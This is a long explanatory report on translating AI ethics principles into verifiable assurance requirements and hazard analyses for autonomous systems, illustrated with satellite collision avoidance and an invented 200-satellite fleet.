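# Turning AI ethics principles into assurance requirements for autonomous systems

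## From principle to evidence: the steps and the terms

AI ethics principles are general demands that artificial intelligence do good, avoid harm, leave people free to decide, treat them fairly and be explainable. They do not specify what any particular system must do. Governments, universities, professional societies and companies have published many lists of such principles since 2017.

Assurance, which comes from engineering, is the work of giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety or ethical acceptability. Regulators and customers rely on it when they decide whether a system may operate. Applying an ethical principle in assurance means working out what the principle requires of a particular system, stating that requirement in a form other people can check, collecting evidence, and arguing that the evidence is good enough. Philosophers, lawyers and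 engineers all contribute to this work and sometimes use the same word to mean different things, so this section defines the terms first.

### What counts as an autonomous system

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. This definition is broad, and others differ. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), acknowledges that there is no consensus and offers a working description. In that description, people give the system high-level goals, and the system perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a person may still supervise it. Its overall activity may be predictable even where its individual actions are not. The ministry contrasts this with automated systems, which also need little human involvement but perform only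 pre-programmed actions. It also cites a NATO definition in which autonomy ranges from fully manual to fully autonomous.

Satellites that avoid collisions show why it is hard to draw a line between automated and autonomous systems. When tracking data indicate that two objects will pass close to each other, software estimates the probability that they will collide. An operator can set a threshold and let the satellite move whenever the estimate exceeds it. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, more than 1,100 a day. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, according to the Space.com article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Starlink satellites move when the estimated probability of collision is above 3 in 10 million, while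 SpaceX puts the industry standard at 1 in 10,000. The company also applies some criteria based on miss distance.

*A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) gives a good reason to treat a satellite that compares a collision probability with a threshold as making a choice, even though it may not count as one under the ministry's wording because it only carries out a programmer's rule. The probability is an estimate that depends on predicted paths, assumed object sizes and tracking quality. Two encounters with the same probability may deserve different responses, for instance if one involves stale tracking data or a spacecraft with a crew. Whoever sets the threshold decides all those cases, possibly years in advance, and gives the machine authority to move. The article is an opinion piece and does not show that any operator has got this wrong, but its point about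 authority holds for any fixed rule, however simple. Oktenli also does not want a person to have to approve every small correction, because at orbital speeds and with such large fleets that could itself be dangerous.

Two meanings of "autonomy" are easy to confuse. Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human approval. Human autonomy, the meaning used in ethics, is people's ability to decide and act for their own reasons. Greater machine autonomy can reduce human autonomy.

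### Five principles from six documents

A widely used short list of principles comes from Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. What worried them was the sheer number of lists. If the lists agreed, they were repeating one another. If they differed, the result was confusion, and at worst a market in which organisations could shop for the principles they liked best. To find out which it was, Floridi and Cowls compared six documents. Each was less than three years old, dealt with AI's effect on society as a whole instead of one industry, and came from a reputable body with several kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope:

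- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference and the work of the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI (2017), from the University of Montreal
- the general principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), from the engineers' association IEEE
- a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a body of the European Commission
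- five principles for an AI code that a UK House of Lords committee put forward in April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society organisations.

Together these yielded 47 principles. Floridi and Cowls left out five of Asilomar's 23 principles because they concern the practicalities of research, and five of the Partnership's eight tenets because they are wholly or partly aims for the organisation itself. Asilomar still supplies 18 of the 47. Because the count depends on these exclusions and many of the principles overlap, another reader could reasonably arrive at a different number.

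Floridi and Cowls then compared the 47 with the four principles commonly used in bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Bioethics seemed to them the nearest relative because it, too, deals with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. The four fitted surprisingly well but left something over. All six documents contain some demand that people be able to understand how AI reaches decisions and to hold someone to account for them. The name for it varies: "transparency" in the Asilomar list, "intelligibility" in the House of Lords report, "understandable and interpretable" in the Partnership's tenets. Floridi and Cowls made it a fifth principle and called it explicability. The five are:

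- Beneficence: AI should promote well-being and the common good, preserve human dignity and help to sustain the planet.
- Non-maleficence: AI should not cause harm, whether by invading privacy, through misuse or by operating outside secure limits. This is a separate demand from beneficence, since a system can do a lot of good and still injure someone.
- Autonomy, meaning human autonomy: people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves and which to delegate to a machine, and should be able to take a delegated decision back. Floridi and Cowls call this a "decide-to-delegate" model, and their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot.
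- Justice: AI should spread its benefits fairly, avoid unfair discrimination and preserve solidarity between people.
- Explicability: people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

The other four principles depend on the fifth. Nobody can tell whether a system is doing harm without some understanding of what it does, and a person who decides to delegate needs to know how the machine would act in their place.

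All 47 principles fit under these five headings. Four documents cover all five, the Partnership's tenets cover four, and IEEE's principles cover three. Human autonomy is missing from both the Partnership's tenets and IEEE's principles, which is odd in IEEE's case because the full title of its document gives autonomous systems as the subject.

Floridi and Cowls add two cautions. First, their sources all came from initiatives with a global scope or from Western liberal democracies, and they say the framework would benefit from the perspectives of regions and cultures that the sample leaves out or under-represents, with China as their main example. Second, similar terms in the documents often stand for different things. Under justice, for instance, the Montreal Declaration addresses eliminating discrimination and Asilomar addresses shared prosperity, while the European group adds the defence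 of mutual assistance such as social insurance. Floridi and Cowls also could not tell from the documents whether non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, falls on the people who develop AI or on the technology. An engineer has to settle this, because a duty on a company and a limit on a machine lead to different requirements.

The framework spread quickly all the same. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, had already used the same synthesis as the basis for 20 policy recommendations. The European Commission's expert group on AI then largely adopted it in its ethics guidelines, and these in turn influenced the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. Floridi chaired the AI4People project and also sat on the Commission's group, so this record is better evidence of influence than of independent agreement. (Other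 critics object to working from principles at all, an argument that matters most when someone has to choose them for a real system.)

### Requirements, evidence and assurance cases

To know what to build, a satellite operator needs requirements, which the five principles do not provide. A requirement states what a system or organisation must do, precisely enough for someone to check whether it does it. SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, describes the step to requirements as a transformation of the users' view of what they want into a technical view of a solution, in measurable terms.

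Principles and requirements are worded differently. In NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a goal. The ethics documents often use "should". The Asilomar principles, for example, state that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which is a goal by NASA's convention. (The UK Ministry of Defence instead uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for recommended practice.) The checklist also warns against unverifiable words such as "safe", "adequate", "robust" and "minimize", and words ending in "-ly". So "the satellites shall operate safely and minimise harm" fails as a requirement, although few people would object to it as a principle. NASA wants a statement that an engineer can confirm by testing, demonstrating, inspecting or analysing the system.

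Evidence is the information that supports a claim about the system. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on assurance cases, divides an item of evidence into four parts: the artefact itself, such as a test report or design description; the scope within which it applies; its uncertainty, including the credibility of its source; and the assumptions that go with it. People often quote only the artefact. But a report that a satellite avoided every collision in simulation is of little use until the reader knows which encounters the simulation included. Engineers use the term operating domain for the conditions in which they intend a system to work and for which its evidence holds.

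An assurance case combines these into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. The top-level claim may include a number, as in the ISO/IEC/IEEE example that the probability of a specific hazard in a year is less than 1 in 1,000. Another of the examples has no number and claims that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed. This flexibility leaves room for ethical claims, few of which have a natural unit. But the second example reports a panel's judgement, so a reader who doubts the panel has nothing else to check.

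The standard's definition calls for an argument that is "convincing and sound", where a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. This is demanding, because real cases rest on tests and estimates, and nobody can be sure of every premise. Elsewhere the standard allows for this by saying that the argument should establish its claims only to a specified level of confidence, and that readers judge for themselves whether the evidence suffices. More important for anyone who has to approve a system, the standard covers only the structure and terminology of an assurance case, not the quality of its contents, so a weak case can conform to it. The owners of a case also have to maintain it after it is accepted, as the system's design, surroundings or use changes.

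The engineering distinction between verification and validation also matters for ethics. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, verification demonstrates that an AI meets its requirements, and validation demonstrates that it meets the user's needs. A system can pass verification and fail validation if somebody wrote the wrong requirements. Ethical principles add a further complication because many of the people they protect are not users, such as the owner of a satellite that another company's satellite might hit.

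### One thread, with an invented fleet

In this invented example, an operator flies 200 Earth-observation satellites that autonomously determine when to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Each year the fleet has 1,000 close approaches that need a manoeuvre, with an average collision probability of 3 in 10,000 per approach if the satellite does nothing. The operator's target is at most 0.001 expected collisions a year from these approaches. "Expected" here means averaged over many years, so the target is not a forecast for any single year.

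The invented fleet makes five manoeuvres per satellite a year, far fewer than SpaceX reports for its Starlink satellites (about 36 for the first generation and 46 for the second). These rates can't be used to judge which fleet is safer, because Starlink satellites also move to avoid much smaller risks.

Taking only the principle of avoiding harm, the chain for the invented fleet runs like this:

1. The principle is that the fleet should avoid harm. On its own this rules out no particular design.
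2. The operator looks for hazards, meaning states or events that could lead to harm, including harm that is not physical. One is that a satellite in the fleet collides with another satellite. That could destroy both, scatter debris and cut off a service that people depend on.
3. The operator writes a requirement: when a close approach needs a manoeuvre, the fleet shall fail to make it in no more than a stated share of cases. The share has to follow from the operator's target, by arithmetic that belongs with the setting of a tolerable risk. Missed manoeuvres are a proxy here, something observable that stands in for the principle.
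4. Engineers produce evidence. They run the avoidance software against a large set of simulated and recorded approaches, count the misses, and record which conditions the tests covered.
5. The operator makes a claim in an assurance case: within its operating domain, the fleet keeps missed manoeuvres below the limit. A further claim rests on that one, namely that the residual risk, the risk that remains after the operator has taken its measures, is acceptable.

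The limit at step 3 covers missed manoeuvres but not needless ones, so the invented fleet could satisfy it by moving at every faint warning. Oktenli lists the drawbacks of such moves: they use propellant, interrupt work, change later encounters, and surprise other operators, whose own forecasts may no longer hold. An operator who cares about harm to others would need a second requirement to cover those effects.

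The limit also does not depend on which operator's satellite gives way. SpaceX reports that, outside its agreements with other operators, their satellites moved to avoid SpaceX's fewer than 20 times in six months, while SpaceX's moved 1,809 times to avoid a single Chinese satellite. Counting missed manoeuvres cannot show whether a burden of that kind is shared fairly, which is a question of justice.

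## Choosing the principles and deciding what they mean for one system

Before writing any requirements, an operator has to choose a list of principles, and someone has to decide what each principle means for the system. The second decision affects the requirements more, because published lists overlap heavily, but two careful people can start from the same word and write conflicting requirements.

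### Three lists compared

Floridi and Cowls wrote their five principles for AI in general. The UK Ministry of Defence published its own five in 2022 for military uses: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. For space, Graham and Thangavel (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Space*, took eight principles that are common across industries and asked which of them suit satellites and the companies that run them. The headings don't line up exactly, so this matching is rough:

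| Floridi and Cowls | UK Ministry of Defence | Graham and Thangavel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | Part of human-centricity | Net benefit to society and the environment (on some lists only) |
| Non-maleficence | Part of human-centricity; bias and harm mitigation; reliability | Security, privacy, reliability; "do no harm" (on some lists only) |
| Human autonomy | No heading of its own; responsibility includes human control | No heading of its own; contestability comes closest |
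| Justice | The part of bias and harm mitigation that concerns bias | Fairness |
| Explicability | Understanding; responsibility | Transparency, explainability, accountability |

The ministry's list gives reliability its own heading, which engineers will welcome because they know how to test for it. It treats justice narrowly, covering bias but not how benefits and burdens are shared. Its human-centricity principle combines beneficence and non-maleficence, which Floridi and Cowls keep separate. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) reproduces the principle's full wording, which covers military personnel, civilians and even the targets of military action. The principle calls for effects on them to be as positive as possible "while taking account of military necessity", so harm becomes something to weigh against benefit.

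The US Department of Defense has a third variant, in which none of the five terms refers to doing good. It wants AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, as reported in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024).

Graham and Thangavel think that security and reliability carry over readily to space, but that contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision), fairness and explainability may matter less there. Their examples of harm include collisions caused by faulty automated manoeuvring and privacy breaches from AI analysis of Earth images. Their doubt about fairness makes sense for software that looks for faults on a single spacecraft, but much less sense for collision avoidance, where one operator's decision to stay put leaves another to use propellant. *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with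 artificial intelligence*, however, calls for both explainability and fairness.

The five-principle list is the better starting point for a satellite fleet, mainly because it includes a broad idea of justice and lists human autonomy separately. Reliability and security can go under non-maleficence. But an operator who interpreted the ministry's list broadly could cover much the same concerns, so deciding what the principles mean needs more attention than choosing between the lists.

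### A board to interpret the list

Taddeo and colleagues argue that much of the work on applying AI ethics goes straight from principles to tools such as checklists and audits. Someone who picks an audit that covers only what can be measured in numbers has already decided part of what the principle means, usually without noticing. Their method adds the missing step of deciding what each principle means. They illustrate it with the ministry's principles, but it would work with any list.

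They are particularly concerned about two failures. One is that developers choose whichever interpretation of a principle suits the product they already planned to build. The other, which they call "ethics devolution", is that an institution announces principles and leaves its employees to work out what these require, although the employees may lack the expertise, time or authority to settle a moral conflict. These employees may reduce the problem to something familiar, such as health and safety.

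Blanchard and colleagues found that existing defence guidance devolves moral decisions to the people using it. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asks project teams whether they have clearly defined tasks and identified the stakeholders, among other things, but gives no criteria for a good answer. Deciding who counts as a stakeholder is a moral decision, and the guidance leaves it to whoever fills in the worksheet. They make a similar complaint about an Australian method, which makes named people responsible for each ethical risk but does not explain how to turn its broad headings into requirements.

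As a remedy, Taddeo and colleagues propose an ethics board that is independent of the institution adopting the principles. The board needs experts in AI, ethics, the relevant law and the institution's own procedures. It also needs the affected parties, which in defence means at least the military, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross that can represent noncombatants. Taddeo and colleagues require these parties to take part in the reasoning, and reject the weaker arrangement in which experts collect opinions at a workshop and then do the ethics themselves. Their model is the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which participants argue for their own positions, consider everyone else's interests rationally, and look for rules whose effects all of them could accept as fair.

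The board's first task is to decide how finely to divide the system's life cycle. Nobody will look for ethical problems at a stage the model leaves out, but too many stages mean applying every principle dozens of times, in a document that quickly goes out of date. Taddeo and colleagues suggest recording the steps in each stage, who is responsible for them and what ethical risks can arise there. In their example model, "user" means the organisation that deploys and monitors the system, and "provider" means whoever supplies or helps to build it.

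| Stage | Who answers for it | Examples of ethical risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement | User | A disproportionate solution; a secretive supplier |
| Design | User and provider | Assumptions that ignore the setting; excessive data collection |
| Development | User and provider | Collecting data without proper consent |
| Evaluation | User and provider | Discrimination; vague instructions for deployment |
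| Operation | User | Improper use; nobody clearly accountable |
| Retirement | User | Missing logs |

They added procurement to an existing five-stage model because the decision to acquire a system at all can be the unethical one.

The second task is to draw requirements from each principle at each stage. Taddeo and colleagues borrow from constitutional law, since a constitution also consists of short, open-ended statements that can conflict. They consider five ways judges read such texts. Literal and contextual readings stay close to the words and their immediate surroundings, and can miss the aim. A historical reading depends on what the legislature intended, but no legislature passed the AI principles. A comparative reading relies on how other courts have interpreted similar texts, and no such tradition exists yet for AI. That leaves the teleological reading, which starts from the purpose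 of a principle. The board identifies the values and rights the principle protects, considers the setting and overall goal, and then chooses requirements that will have a useful effect. The board may consult drafting documents to find the purpose, so the teleological reading can include some historical reading.

A project moves from one stage to the next only when it has met the resulting requirements, and the institution may ask the board to judge whether it has.

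The third task is balancing. Suppose one design is more robust and another more transparent. The board can't put robustness above transparency for all purposes, so it states a conditional order of precedence: under these conditions the first principle prevails, under those conditions the second. It can express this as a tolerance, meaning how strictly a project has to meet a given requirement. The example in the paper is a supplier whose work is hard to trace. Whether the military uses the supplier's system for support tasks or for attacks, the same gap in responsibility may open up, but the consequences are far worse in an attack, so the board would allow much less slack. (PRAISE, a pattern for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, has a trade-off procedure of its own.)

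Taddeo and colleagues work through one case, the principle of human-centricity at the procurement stage. They take its purpose to be respect for people whom the system may affect and for the environment, balanced against military necessity. From this they derive four requirements:

- an analysis of the system's ethical risks, with an effective plan to reduce them
- a cost–benefit analysis showing that the system has military or organisational value and that any breach of rights or values is proportionate
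- a comparison showing that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives
- evidence that the supplier has effective transparency policies, robust ways of tracing its work and no record of withholding necessary information.

Taddeo and colleagues describe these measures as purely hypothetical, because no board of the kind they propose produced them. The example therefore shows the form of the output but isn't evidence that the method works. One weakness is that the cost–benefit requirement appears word for word, and the risk analysis in nearly the same words, in the paper's other example, which is for a different principle, "justified and overridable uses". If two principles lead to the same paperwork, interpreting them has done little to distinguish them. "Effective" and "robust" would also fail NASA's checklist for requirements, although the paper treats putting the requirements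 into operation and verifying them as outside its scope.

Independence could also be harder to achieve than the method suggests. The board needs people who know the institution well, and such people tend to have ties to it. Taddeo sits on the Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory board, and the ministry sponsored the research, as the paper discloses.

Even a good board would not make all the moral decisions. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, in police work, companies, research and support for survivors. The interviewees often had sincere ethical commitments, but their institutions and professions shaped which concerns they recognised as ethical problems and which of those ended up in the design. Some of the weightiest choices looked technical, such as which data to use as a proxy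 for trafficking. Developers use some features of escort advertisements as warning signs, but those features also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Fourteen interviews in one field can't establish how common this is, but they give a board a reason to stay involved when engineers choose proxies, even after the principles have apparently become requirements.

### Munn's case against principles

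Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

By "meaningless" he means that the key terms are too contested to guide anyone. Under the Montreal Declaration, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but computing helps people communicate and trade while its carbon emissions damage the habitats of other species. The oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. A company can define "beneficence" or "justice" to fit a product it has already planned, so it doesn't even need to search different lists for easy principles.

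A fair defence of vague principles is that people who disagree about the definition of fairness or privacy still agree about many cases, and that a broad word can be useful where no single measure fits everywhere. For example, when a system can't perfectly detect a trait that is more common in one group than in another, some reasonable measures of fairness conflict mathematically, and the right choice among them may differ between medicine and policing. A guideline can require the developer to choose a measure, apply it and publish the choice. However, this still leaves the choice to the developer, which Taddeo and colleagues wanted to avoid. Publishing it helps a customer who can buy something else, but does little for the owner of a satellite in the path of someone else's fleet.

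The charge of isolation concerns the places where people build AI. Munn describes a technology industry with a record of sexism and racism, and degree courses that treat ethics as an extra. A survey of 12 Australian university curricula found that they covered professional conduct but included little on the good of society. A code of ethics for a product won't fix problems in the company that makes it. Taddeo and colleagues accept much of this and consider their own method insufficient without training, enforcement and an institution that takes ethics seriously. But Munn's evidence comes mostly from large technology companies and universities, and a satellite operator may have quite different faults.

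Munn's third charge, that principles lack enforcement, has the most direct support from the space sector. His example is the advisory council that Google announced in 2019, which could review the company's projects but not veto them. Defenders reply that enforcement can come from elsewhere, because guidelines can grow into technical standards that laws then refer to. With the European Union's CE mark, many manufacturers certify their own products against legal requirements. These points are true, but somebody still has to create the obligation. For a doctoral thesis completed in 2025, Graham surveyed 103 professionals in space and AI and interviewed 15 experts, most of them Australian. According to ADM+S's *Dr Thomas Graham*, a summary on the Australian research centre's website, the respondents knew about responsible AI but had put little of it into practice, and with limited resources they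 were likely to prioritise it only if it became compulsory. They still preferred voluntary standards but accepted that binding rules would be necessary in the long run.

Munn also argues that principles are dangerous because they absorb money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. He recommends thinking more broadly, about power and the communities that bear the harm, and more narrowly, about accuracy, auditing and documentation. The narrower work is close to what assurance engineers already do. One of the tools he recommends still requires principles, because it is an audit that lets developers check at each stage how well their work matches those of their organisation. Munn's argument is strong against an organisation that only publishes a list of principles, but considerably weaker when the organisation uses that list to decide what to measure.

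### Experiments with codes and reminders

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, works as a basis for ethical decisions, as the ACM intends. Munn cites the experiment, as do Taddeo and colleagues.

The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each read about an imaginary company that had just hired them as a lead developer. For 78 participants, chosen at random, the description said that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and included a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered 11 short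 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online or from an earlier study of business students. One offered a choice between copying company data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Participants could choose either of two actions or answer that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or for professionals. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether the students had opened the page with the code. Excluding the two who apparently hadn't read it did not change the result.

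This does not show that codes have no effect. On a question about collecting user data, 52% of the students who saw the code chose the second option, against 35% of those who did not, but with groups of 29 and 34 people even this difference was not statistically significant. Some of the dilemmas were too easy to reveal much. For example, nearly everyone said they would stay late at the office. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues list among the study's limits its sample size, its restricted choice of answers and its reliance on what people said they would do.

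Nineteen of the students recognised that a dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only then. None of the 19 was willing to write such software, and the students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing. Knowing about a real case may influence people when a code of ethics doesn't. But the study did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways.

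A larger trial of a code of ethics had a similar result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see or not see a multimedia version of the 2018 ACM code, and found no measurable change in their answers to ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. They note that participants encountered the code passively, and suggest testing more active methods.

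Both trials relied on questionnaires, but Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined real work. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers, mostly from a university training course, write software to predict people's mathematical skill from details on a job application. One group received training data that represented the population poorly, and a second received better data. A third received the poor data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. A fourth received the poor data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the group as a whole did worse than the group given only the reminder. Better data reduced bias the most.

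This is more useful to an assurance team than another null result about codes. A requirement on the training data would have done more than an appeal to the engineers' conscience, and written advice helped only where someone made sure that people used it. A smaller study, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), drew on 7 interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, and also concluded that organisations do too little to put ethical guidelines into practice. None of these studies tested a board that turns principles into binding requirements, so the method of Taddeo and colleagues remains untested by experiments of this kind.

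### Reading the five principles for the invented fleet

In the invented example, the operator of the 200 satellites adopts the five principles and sets up a board that includes other satellite operators and people who depend on the images. The board limits itself to the system that decides on avoidance manoeuvres. That choice already excludes something, because the privacy of people on the ground depends on what the operator does with the images and needs a separate review. These are some of the readings the board could consider:

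- Beneficence could mean keeping the images coming, since a satellite that is manoeuvring may miss a flood that a relief agency needs to see. It could also mean keeping orbits usable for everyone, including people who never buy an image.
- Non-maleficence could mean avoiding collisions in the 1,000 close approaches a year. A wider reading adds the harm that an avoidance manoeuvre can itself do, for instance by moving a satellite into the path of a third spacecraft.
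- Human autonomy could refer to the operator's own staff and their power to overrule a satellite. Or it could refer to other operators, who can't plan for their own spacecraft if the fleet moves unpredictably.
- Justice could concern who has to move out of the way, or whose images the operator gives up when a satellite moves.
- Explicability could mean that the fleet's engineers can reconstruct why a satellite moved. Another operator would probably care more about advance notice and a named person to call.

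The board disagrees most about justice, because several readings sound fair until someone counts the manoeuvres each would require. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 approaches involve one university satellite that can manoeuvre. If the two sides take turns, each makes 50 manoeuvres a year. That is one every four years for each of the fleet's 200 satellites, and almost one a week for the university's. If every satellite should instead carry the same load, the university's moves about once in two years and the fleet does nearly all the rest. A board member might even argue that the fleet should always give way, since it brought most of the traffic. Each rule is easy to write down and check, but the principle of justice doesn't determine which one to use.

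The board also needs an order of precedence for when principles conflict. Explicability favours warning other operators before a satellite moves, while non-maleficence favours moving in time to avoid a collision. The invented fleet can do both when it has two days' warning of a close approach, so the board makes prior notice mandatory in that case. If only 30 minutes remain, the board lets the satellite move first and requires the operator to explain the manoeuvre afterwards.

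## Finding the hazards and the people they affect

A hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could cause harm. The invented fleet's board has decided what the five principles mean, but nobody has yet worked out how the 200 satellites might violate them, so the operator needs a hazard analysis. Engineers designed most of the methods for physical accidents, but the methods can also find other kinds of harm, provided someone first lists the people who could suffer them.

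### The boundary, the operating domain and the people affected

The analyst first decides what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. In one of their examples, the designers of a nuclear power station can't control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and any deaths that follow are what they call a loss.

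In the invented fleet, the system consists of the satellites, the avoidance software, the control centre and its staff. Debris, other operators' satellites and the suppliers of tracking data are outside it. The operator can't stop another satellite from moving unexpectedly, but it can control whether its own software assumes the other satellite will stay on its path.

The operating domain comes next, because it determines which situations the search has to cover. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. Its engineers had to make sure it could retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. The hazards they considered included flying too close to a surface and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion, and the list would be different for the same drone above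 ground.

The invented operator lists a range of altitudes, a minimum warning time of 30 minutes, a maximum age for tracking data and a working thruster on each satellite. Radiation, signal delay and other conditions of space will add to this list. For each one, the operator also needs to decide what a satellite should do when the condition no longer holds, for instance when the tracking data are too old.

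To find the losses that matter, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. Their examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators. The invented operator's list is longer, because it includes people outside that circle:

| Who | What they could lose |
| --- | --- |
| The operator's staff | The power to overrule a satellite |
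| Image customers, including relief agencies | Images they need in an emergency |
| Operators whose satellites can manoeuvre | Spacecraft, propellant, the ability to plan ahead |
| Operators whose satellites cannot manoeuvre | Spacecraft they have no means of protecting |
| Astronauts | Their lives |
| People who appear in the images, or whose homes do | Privacy and sometimes safety |
| Future users of the same orbits | Orbits free enough of debris to use |

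The list separates operators who can manoeuvre from those who can't because the same fleet decision affects them differently, and a single row for "other operators" would hide the difference. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, expect autonomous systems in general to affect groups unevenly.

### Three ways to search

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system could fail. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes an analyst dividing the system into components, recording what each one is for, and asking how it could fail, why, and what effect that would have at the next level up. In the invented fleet, a valve sticks shut and prevents a thruster from firing, so the satellite stays on a collision course. FMEA suits hardware and designs advanced enough to have a parts list.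 Its main limitation is that it considers one cause at a time.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from intended behaviour. Chemical engineers developed it in the early 1960s, and an international standard now covers it. A facilitator leads a team of specialists through the design, applying guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to each function. If the invented fleet is meant to announce every planned manoeuvre to other operators, "late" suggests an announcement that arrives after they have fixed their own plans, and "less" suggests one that reaches only some of them. Newcomers can take part because a deviation from the plan is easy to understand. However, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that HAZOP assumes that the intended behaviour is itself safe. The guide words therefore give little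 help when the intended behaviour is hazardous.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats an accident as a control problem, a failure to keep the system within limits, whether or not anything broke. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, which had to switch off its descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements, so the software treated them as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, their work on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, Ishimatsu et al. (2010) explain that software most often contributes to accidents in this way, by sending a dangerous command or omitting a necessary one.

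An STPA analyst first lists losses and system-level hazards, preferably no more than about ten. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Next, the analyst examines every command for ways it could be unsafe, and finally looks for what could cause each one.

STPA suits systems in which software makes decisions or several controllers share a task, and it works best early, while the design can still change. Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA required participants to understand the method much more deeply than HAZOP did, and that its text-heavy records sometimes hindered group work.

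### One control action: the avoidance manoeuvre

In the invented fleet, each satellite's avoidance software is a controller. It commands the thrusters, and its feedback includes tracking data, the satellite's own position and the plans that other operators have announced. Staff on the ground supervise it and can overrule it. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Each entry must include the circumstances, since a manoeuvre that is dangerous in one situation is necessary in another. For the command "carry out an avoidance manoeuvre", the invented operator's analysts write:

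| How the command is unsafe | Circumstances | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not done when needed | A close approach needs a manoeuvre and the other object is a dead satellite | The satellite must manoeuvre in every close approach that needs it, unless another operator has confirmed that its satellite will move instead |
| Done when it creates a new danger | The new path passes close to a third spacecraft, or the other satellite is moving the same way | A manoeuvre must not leave the satellite above the operator's collision threshold for any object |
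| Done too early or too late | Other operators have had no notice, although there was time to give it; or too little time remains to open up enough distance | The satellite must start after giving any notice that time allows, and while the manoeuvre can still bring the risk below the threshold |
| Stopped too soon | The thrusters stop before the satellite reaches the planned change in speed | If a manoeuvre ends early, the fleet must detect this and either complete it or tell other operators the actual path |

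Most of these constraints simply rule out the unsafe action. They leave the design open, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, but they aren't yet testable requirements. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) where a number is still needed.

The third row depends on orbital mechanics. Suppose a satellite in low orbit changes its speed by one centimetre per second along its direction of travel. This slightly alters its orbital period, and the effect accumulates. After half an hour the satellite is only a few tens of metres from where it would have been, but after a day it is about 2.6 kilometres away. A manoeuvre that works well with a day's warning may therefore be useless at the last minute, even if the thrusters perform perfectly.

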